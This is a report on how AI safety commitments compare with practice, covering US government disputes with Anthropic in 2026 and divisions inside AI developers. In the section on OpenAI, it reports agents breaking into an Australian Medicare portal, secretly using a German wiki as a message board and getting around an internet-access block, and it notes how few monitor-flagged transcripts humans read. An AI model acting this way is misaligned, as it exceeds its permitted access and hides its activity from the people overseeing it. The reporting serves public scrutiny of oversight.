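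Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they read only the frameworks, they may underrate a company that does more than its framework says and overrate one that does less. They report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its test results, although its framework promised to share such results. They also note that they scored whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is. A company can therefore earn a high mark for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model reaches it in time.

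A high score may sometimes be a warning sign. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability. The leaders may be able to learn from those companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies away from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. No one has yet measured whether companies with better frameworks behave better. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest in the ranking, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

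California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company can respond by improving its practice to match the framework or by weakening the framework, which narrows the gap between the two without making anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues found framework revisions that replaced firm wording with terms such as "may" without clear justification.

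### Can a statement pull practice after it?

Some scholars regard the gap between statements and practice as a normal stage on the way to better conduct. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that announcing an ideal of corporate social responsibility before meeting it may help a company reach it, because employees and critics can invoke the public statement as a standard. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, their critics would have less to hold them to.

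Inside a company, the pressure to match practice to public statements comes from particular people. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how employees with some discretion can treat a symbolic commitment as real and build substantive work on it, which narrows the gap. An engineer who wants time for a safety test has a stronger case if the chief executive has publicly promised such tests. However, Ren and colleagues report from earlier research that raising ethical concerns can become a personal liability, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. A company that depends on such people may lose this pressure when they leave.

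In the White House scores, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. This gap could suggest that commitments improve practice over time, since the first group had longer to act on them, but two months is a small difference when both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business already suited the commitments. Their study has no scores from before the signatures, so it cannot show that any company changed its conduct because it signed.

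Research on governments has a longer record to work with. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) compared countries' ratification of human rights treaties with their later conduct. It found that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that some behaved worse afterwards. Links to international civil society were associated with better conduct, probably because activists could use the treaties' legitimacy against governments that had signed without meaning it. These results suggest that a promise has little effect unless there are people able to use it.

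The Soviet Union supplies evidence on both sides. In 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included promises to respect human rights, and Soviet newspapers printed the text. The next year a group of Moscow dissidents began collecting and publishing evidence of violations, citing the promises their government had made. The authorities imprisoned many of them, and the group disbanded in 1982. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that such campaigns nevertheless helped change Soviet policy in the later 1980s, although economic decline and Gorbachev's own views are rival explanations.

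Within a few years, the Soviet leadership made two promises it did not intend to keep, one at Helsinki and one in the weapons convention. Soviet citizens could see violations of the Helsinki promises and quote the text. Hardly anyone who knew about the weapons programme was free to speak, and the convention had no inspectors, so for most of two decades nobody could use it against the government. Many AI safety commitments are closer to the weapons convention, because the tests, thresholds and release decisions are inside the company. Even under better conditions, the Helsinki promises took more than a decade to have whatever effect they had, which is far too slow for a promise about a developer's next model.

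## The United States government's conflicting acts on AI in 2026

A government usually leaves more evidence of its conduct than a company does, because its orders, lawsuits and letters to contractors tend to become public. In 2026, several of the US government's acts on AI seemed to contradict one another. The Defense Department excluded a developer's products as a security risk while one of its agencies kept using them. President Trump cancelled an order on reviewing AI models and later signed a smaller one. White House officials stopped the government's main testing unit from publishing its results, then told developers two months later to expect more testing.

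The conflicting acts may reflect disagreement between parts of the government. The president may also have changed his mind, some threats may have been bargaining tactics, and courts and agencies may have been doing their different legal jobs. Court rulings and signed determinations help to distinguish these explanations, but most accounts of motive come from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

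### Two laws and one supplier

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It would not let anyone use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful use". On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

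On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

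Hegseth relied on two statutes at once, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
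| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier who openly enforces the terms of its contract is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. She wrote that the government's actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

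The D.C. Circuit majority read the other statute more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. He cited Claude's refusal of some government users' requests and a disagreement between Anthropic and the department over whether the contract allowed a particular operation overseas, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might fail at a critical moment. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic had since fixed the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)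 points out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, objected that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Congress wrote two definitions and each court applied the one relevant to its case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Some of that difference may be because the California case also covered broader federal restrictions.

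The appeal ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

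### Agencies that still wanted Anthropic's models

In the spring, Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Federal agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use it, and the office said it was looking into the matter. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms. Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts, but it could work with the rest of the government while the litigation continued.

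An unnamed administration official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but none with the Department of War. The official claimed that every other agency wanted Anthropic's products, reasoning that the Department of Energy, for instance, worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid and has no stake in an argument about autonomous weapons. This is one person's account, but it fits the agencies' legal duties, since the Department of Energy helps to protect the grid and the Treasury helps to protect the financial system.

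Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the two positions were compatible. He told a conference that Anthropic would not be a vendor to his department, but that the government as a whole had to examine what Mythos could do and use it to find and patch vulnerabilities. MeriTalk reported that he distinguished this from ordinary purchasing and said the government would do the same with OpenAI's models.

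Although the National Security Agency (NSA) belongs to the Defense Department, it still had permission to use Anthropic's products despite the ban, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), apparently a New York Times report. Senior NSA officials argued that patching the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. An unnamed official who had recently left said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

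Michael's distinction explains some of this. The department could reasonably treat a tool for finding flaws differently from a weapon, because a refused task causes a delay in the first case and may lead to deaths in the second. But the chief information officer had ordered the removal of all Anthropic products, and Hegseth had found that no less intrusive measure would be enough. If the department could let the NSA keep Mythos, it could probably have designed a narrower exclusion from the start.

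In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard that they could disregard the instruction for now. The Air Force seems to have been carrying out a standing order when it set the deadline, because 180 days from Hegseth's determination ended on 30 August. The reversal is harder to explain. It came before Lin's ruling, though government lawyers may have expected to lose. Officials may also have discovered that contractors could not comply in time. After the September ruling, Steptoe expected the department to press contractors again.

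Bargaining probably played some part in the dispute. Trump and Hegseth announced their punishments after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it in classified systems. Michael later listed eight companies with new agreements and said the whole industry had accepted the same terms "except for one". Publicly punishing Anthropic may have helped persuade the others to agree. But the designation achieved little against Anthropic itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described talks in the days before the designation as productive, and the department spent the rest of the year defending the designation in court.

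A change of mind by Trump explains even less, because he did not lift the designation when his staff began negotiating for access to Mythos. Differences between units better explain the agencies' behaviour, while the court rulings mostly show judges doing their job. Someone who read Hegseth's determination in March could have correctly predicted that Anthropic would lose its Pentagon business, but would probably have been wrong to conclude that the department had stopped using Anthropic's models.

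### The cancelled order on model reviews

White House staff spent months on an executive order that would have required an extended government review of AI models, and they consulted industry executives about it. Trump scrapped it in May. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had persuaded him to do so. The decision surprised and displeased Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could cripple the banks. They urged Trump to act, and he later signed a slimmed-down version of the order.

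Wiles told others that Sacks had done it in a last-minute call, according to people the article does not name. Sacks had no formal authority over the order. He had given up his post as the administration's AI "czar" in March and become co-chair of an advisory council. But he had some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because a president with little time for the subject trusted his judgement. A senior official told the Journal that Trump was "interested" in AI but did not use it all the time.

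By June, officials were carrying out the narrower order. In early August they told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that the government would review new models. Reviewers would check whether a model could help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. The policy exempted open models, which users can download and modify. An executive whose company had been briefed, speaking anonymously, said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

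The White House had still not published the review framework in early September, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). A month later, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had already managed voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reviews were legally voluntary, but a company that had watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic might doubt how freely it could refuse.

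The same dispute returned in August over a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google for an industry-funded body that would set standards, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers. Many executives liked the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk did not, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each of them told Trump so, according to people familiar with the conversations, and he did not agree to set up the body. In mid-September he declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

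Trump made both decisions on the review order himself, so he did literally change his mind. But his stated aims, to build faster than China and to avoid rules that would slow developers down, hardly changed during the year. He may simply have accepted different estimates of what an order would do, first from Sacks and then from Wiles and Bessent. Bendor and Hammond doubt that presidents bargain with their own advisers, and this case fits their view. The reports describe advisers persuading Trump, with the side that reached him last often getting its way.

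Division among his staff still mattered because it determined what Trump heard and when. Bessent is responsible for the banking system, and Sacks had argued for limited government from the start. Sacks also had investments, and his firm had sold only some of its AI holdings. Some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Hindustan Times does not report what they found, and a personal interest would not show that his advice was insincere. No court or congressional vote stopped the May order, so the separation of powers cannot explain what happened to it.

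The White House did not deny any of this in detail. Liz Huston, a spokeswoman, said the administration was committed to innovation, the safe deployment of advanced models and national security. All the administration's factions could agree with that statement, because it left open which aim would prevail when they conflicted. Industry executives said the changes confused them, and White House officials complained about mixed messages from the executives. A developer who asked the drafting team in April what the government would do might have received a sincere, well-informed answer that was out of date within weeks.

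### What happened to the testing unit

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in Trump's second term. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

In April a former Anthropic researcher took over as CAISI's director, and days later the White House asked him to resign. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason. In May, while officials were finishing the executive order, they told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. After Trump signed the order,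 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models for use inside the government.

Nearly all of this comes from people familiar with the matter, who disagreed about its meaning. Some saw it as Cairncross and his allies taking control of model testing, and some were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House national-security memorandum published at about the same time is firmer evidence because its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. Huston replied that the president's agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that the entire administration was "working closely together".

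Officials repeated that message in September at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Curi reported that the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were competing for influence over AI policy. A White House spokesperson answered, "This is fake news," and Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, told reporters, "We're one team." Some of the evidence of division at the meeting was weak. One source said Musk would have come in person if the two offices had coordinated better, but another said he had always planned to appear by video.

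On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing unit to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a Reuters summary published by CNA. This contradicts the public line, but the official was not a neutral witness, because anyone proposing such a move has a reason to say that the existing arrangement does not work.

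A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the unit jointly six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, Cairncross was already one of CAISI's managers, at Lutnick's invitation, when he told it to stop publishing in June. Such shared management creates common agency, though the reports do not show whether the three men wanted different results from the tests.

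By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its second director of the year had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación published the full story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the unit no longer published its findings.

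Conflict between government units can explain the complaints about duplicated work and the argument over who should run the tests. But a unitary actor could also have produced most of these events. A White House that wanted to control sensitive findings about hacking and biological weapons would replace a director it distrusted, stop publication and bring the senior staff closer. These steps all serve the same aim, which is not true of the Anthropic dispute or the review order. The president may lawfully reorganise the executive branch in this way, and nothing in the reports suggests that Trump changed his mind about CAISSI. Bargaining could account for the first director's removal if officials meant it to pressure Anthropic, but no named source has said so.

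Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might now soften or suppress the unit's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. The halt to publication makes it hard for outsiders to tell which has happened. Before June, anyone could read CAISI's assessment of a model and compare it with the developer's claims. A company can still say that the government has tested its model, but the public may not learn what the testers found.

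### A force to coordinate the rest

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reported that the force answered to Trump and Wiles when it was created.

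The White House released few details, so the fullest description comes from press reports of the force's charter, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises. Clayton has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael of the Pentagon
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing

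Vice President Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside. The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Under its charter, the task force would also examine whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

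The force therefore brings together people who had been on opposite sides for months. Curi places Wiles and Bessent among those who favour some oversight, and Sacks and Michael among those wary of it. Kupor told her that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else", and that they agreed on the need to win. Hardly anyone in the administration would dispute that aim, but it does not settle whether to exempt open models or who should run the tests. Kupor also said that people in Washington have different views, and that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

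The force makes recommendations, and no report describes it as having the power to bind a developer or overrule a department. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that AI companies met government officials early in December to discuss next steps under a voluntary safety accord that leading developers had signed at the White House in September.

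The Justice Department set up a task force of its own with a memorandum of 13 October, and announced it on 5 November. The attorney general or his designees lead it, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review lists six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
- keep investigations by different offices from colliding
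- recommend priorities for enforcement
- serve as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force
- take over the work of an AI task force that the department had announced in January
- write guidance on prosecutions and advise on legislation

The memorandum says prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. It does not appear to require the task force's approval, so this is not quite a clearance point in Pressman and Wildavsky's sense. Notification can still slow a case down, and it gives a company's lawyers another office to lobby. But it also makes two US attorneys' offices less likely to pursue the same developer on incompatible theories without knowing it.

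The Justice Department created a second coordinating body within ten days of the first. The second did not necessarily duplicate the first, because a presidential task force cannot direct individual prosecutions as the attorney general can. But a developer that wants to know the government's position on AI risk now has at least five places to ask: the Super Intelligence Force, CAISSI, the national cyber director, the science office and the task force at the Justice Department, which is the only one of these that can prosecute the developer.

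### Who speaks and who can bind in China

American negotiators face a similar question about China. Its foreign ministry speaks for the country on AI safety abroad and published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions launched in 2025, is the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An industry alliance collected voluntary safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies in December 2024. None of these bodies can order a developer to withdraw a model.

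The Cyberspace Administration of China can order a company to suspend a service. It and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules deal largely with content, personal data and the lawful use of training data, and they do not cover systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China. A national standards committee has published a voluntary framework that discusses more extreme risks, including loss of control over AI.

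So a foreign official who hears a Chinese diplomat warn about catastrophic risk should not assume that the regulator enforces anything on the subject. The same caution applies to private remarks. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that some Chinese officials have talked privately about forms of arms control for AI, though no one knows how it might work.

In the United States, CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities but cannot compel a developer to submit one. Congress has given the Commerce Department the power to restrict exports and the Pentagon the power to refuse to buy. The American reviews test whether models help with biological weapons and hacking, but they are voluntary and leave out open models. The Chinese assessment is compulsory but concentrates on other things. A Chinese company could therefore publish an open model for Americans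 to download freely, and neither the American review nor the 2023 Chinese rules would require anyone to test whether it helps people make biological weapons.

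## Divisions inside AI developers

An AI developer is much smaller than a government, and its chief executive can give orders to everyone in it, but its units still have different aims. Hardly any of them can both make a safety commitment and carry it out. The table describes a typical large developer, though details vary between companies.

| Unit | What it can promise | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
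| Research | Which problems it will study | Safety work that needs its experts or its share of the computing power |
| Safety | Which tests it will run before a release | A release, but only if the company's leaders accept its verdict |
| Product | Launch dates, and limits on what customers may do with a model | A full test, by handing the model over late |
| Security | How it will guard model weights and respond to intrusions | Access to systems, including access for outside testers |
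| Policy and lobbying | Support for a law | A public statement, or the company's backing for a bill |
| Board | Anything in the company's name, including a pause | A release, or the chief executive's continued employment |
| Investors | Money, often with conditions | The next round of funding |
| Outside contractors | A particular test by a particular date | Only their own part of the work |

A few senior people usually have formal authority over a model's release. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, list chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and "responsible scaling officers", who oversee a company's safety framework. However, much of the real authority lies with whoever runs the tests and summarises the results.

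AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, now do much of the research and much of the checking at these companies. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that its systems escalated at most one in 10,000 internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. An agent at an AI developer can do something important that no employee knows about, whereas at General Motors somebody always knew each piece of the ignition switch problem.

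Each episode below raises the same four questions: whether people lacked information they needed, whether units wanted different things, whether the leaders openly changed their policy, and whether an executive acted on his own account. The answer to more than one can be yes, and a yes to any of them does not rule out insincerity.

### OpenAI before 2025

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the formal authority to remove him, but the staff and the main investor could put enough pressure on it to reverse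 the decision.

Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. If so, the people with the most formal authority in the company lacked information that its product staff had. In response, OpenAI cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required it.

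The other episode concerns computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20 per cent and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the two who had led the team, wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and would do it.

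The pledge did not specify how much the team would receive in any one year, so OpenAI could have delivered little by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. That defence became much weaker once OpenAI dissolved the team. The leaders who reportedly refused the requests knew of the pledge, so ignorance is not a good explanation either. Units were competing for a scarce resource, and the leaders seem to have decided who would get it without announcing that they had changed their minds.

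In October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that alignment work now received a "low double-digit percentage" of all the company's computing power, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That could be more than OpenAI pledged, because the pledge was for 20 per cent of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If the company's total has grown tenfold since then, 12 per cent of it is six times what OpenAI promised. However, "alignment" may now include making current products follow instructions, which was not the Superalignment team's task.

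The second change came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself under terms negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A safety and security committee of the non-profit's board can now order the company to halt a release, though such an order would still depend on what the staff told the committee.

### From the Medicare breach to the email

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent a question about medical spending in an internal evaluation. When the agent could not get the data it was seeking from one Australian health agency, it broke into a portal that published statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public statistics but, according to the government, no personal information.

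Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, largely from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
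| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notices the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates the impact "low", informs Australia's digital intelligence agency and closes the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

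Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. This part of the delay came from a lack of information, which was predictable when staff read so few of the records that agents leave. OpenAI is still responsible for it, since it decided how closely to monitor its own evaluations.

For at least another 29 days, the Australians did not know what the security team knew. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more facts before it spoke to those affected. He apologised, called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

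His explanation accounts for some of the 29 days but not for OpenAI's choice of address. The email described a "security vulnerability" in the portal and offered a briefing. Security researchers normally report flaws in other people's systems this way, and to this kind of inbox. OpenAI's security team may have followed that routine because it had none for telling a government that the company's own model had broken in. A policy team that had heard of the breach in August would probably have phoned someone in Canberra. Kwon's promise to use "all the right channels" in future fits this reading, but it is still an inference.

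A less charitable reading is that OpenAI hoped to avoid attention. Its agents had earlier used a German wiki as an improvised message board, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. On 5 September, after a press report, OpenAI conceded that such incidents called for more transparency, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026). It emailed Services Australia within five days, and the embarrassment may have hastened that email. But Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email, so if OpenAI had been determined to hide the breach, it could have said nothing.

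The Australian government was divided too. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. On the ninth day, a member of the minister's staff texted to ask whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute, and the agency's head of information security replied that it had not. The day before, he had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's agreement, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the public silence after 10 September.

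OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, and it is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. In a later case, on 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. Better monitoring had cut the wait for information from weeks to minutes, and OpenAI now took longer to act on the alert than to receive it.

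### OpenAI's views on regulation and its president's money

OpenAI's executives spent much of 2026 calling for federal rules on AI safety. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and spent money on at least 48 congressional races. In September, Brockman signed for OpenAI the White House safety accord, which commits the company to work with independent auditors.

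OpenAI replied on 1 June, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that the company did not direct Leading the Future and that no outside political group spoke for it. The money was the Brockmans' own, and Leading the Future says that it has never received funding from OpenAI.

The line between the person and the company is less clear than the statement suggests. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the group. OpenAI says he was consulted at the start and has no current involvement. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated non-profit Build American AI, described OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders and said the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI denied that the company or the Brockmans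 had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money, but that would mean someone inside the operation did not treat the donation as purely personal. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* summarises a WIRED interview in which Brockman tied his political giving to OpenAI's mission.

Conflict between units also played a part. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, according to an employee who spoke to Transformer. They also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI published its statement, withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said staff could now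 show the statement to congressional aides, which implies that the aides had been drawing conclusions about OpenAI from Brockman's donation.

People who listed OpenAI as their employer donated about $220,000 to three candidates known for supporting AI regulation, according to an analysis of federal records reported by Inc. (2026). Guardrails Alliance, which campaigners formed to counter Leading the Future, had raised about $740,000 by 30 June, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future.

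OpenAI employees had more effect inside the company than in the election. The Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million to Leading the Future but backed out in September. Brockman said that the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with the reversal. AI developers depend on researchers whom their rivals would gladly hire, which gives those researchers influence beyond their formal authority.

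Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is some evidence that its own support is sincere, because the company gave up a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI, and OpenAI wants federal law to follow the strongest state laws, so both can say they support federal regulation while disagreeing about what should be in it.

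A company can sincerely welcome auditors it chooses while people close to it resist auditors that a state would impose. In May, Build American AI supported the Illinois bill but criticised its requirement for third-party audits of advanced models, fearing that the audits could become politicised, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Four months later, Brockman signed an accord that voluntarily accepted independent auditors.

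Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. It spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary, and then endorsed that law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of the 48 candidates the group backed won seats in November, many of them safe ones. A legislator could reasonably rely on OpenAI's June statement to learn what the company would support, but the statement was a poor guide to how its president's money would affect the next Congress.

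Anthropic's giving is easier to interpret because the money came from the company itself and the donation is consistent with its public statements. It gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state AI rules, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly criticised such laws. Both the donation and the statements could still serve the company's commercial interests, for example if smaller competitors found strict rules harder to meet.

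### The model OpenAI held back

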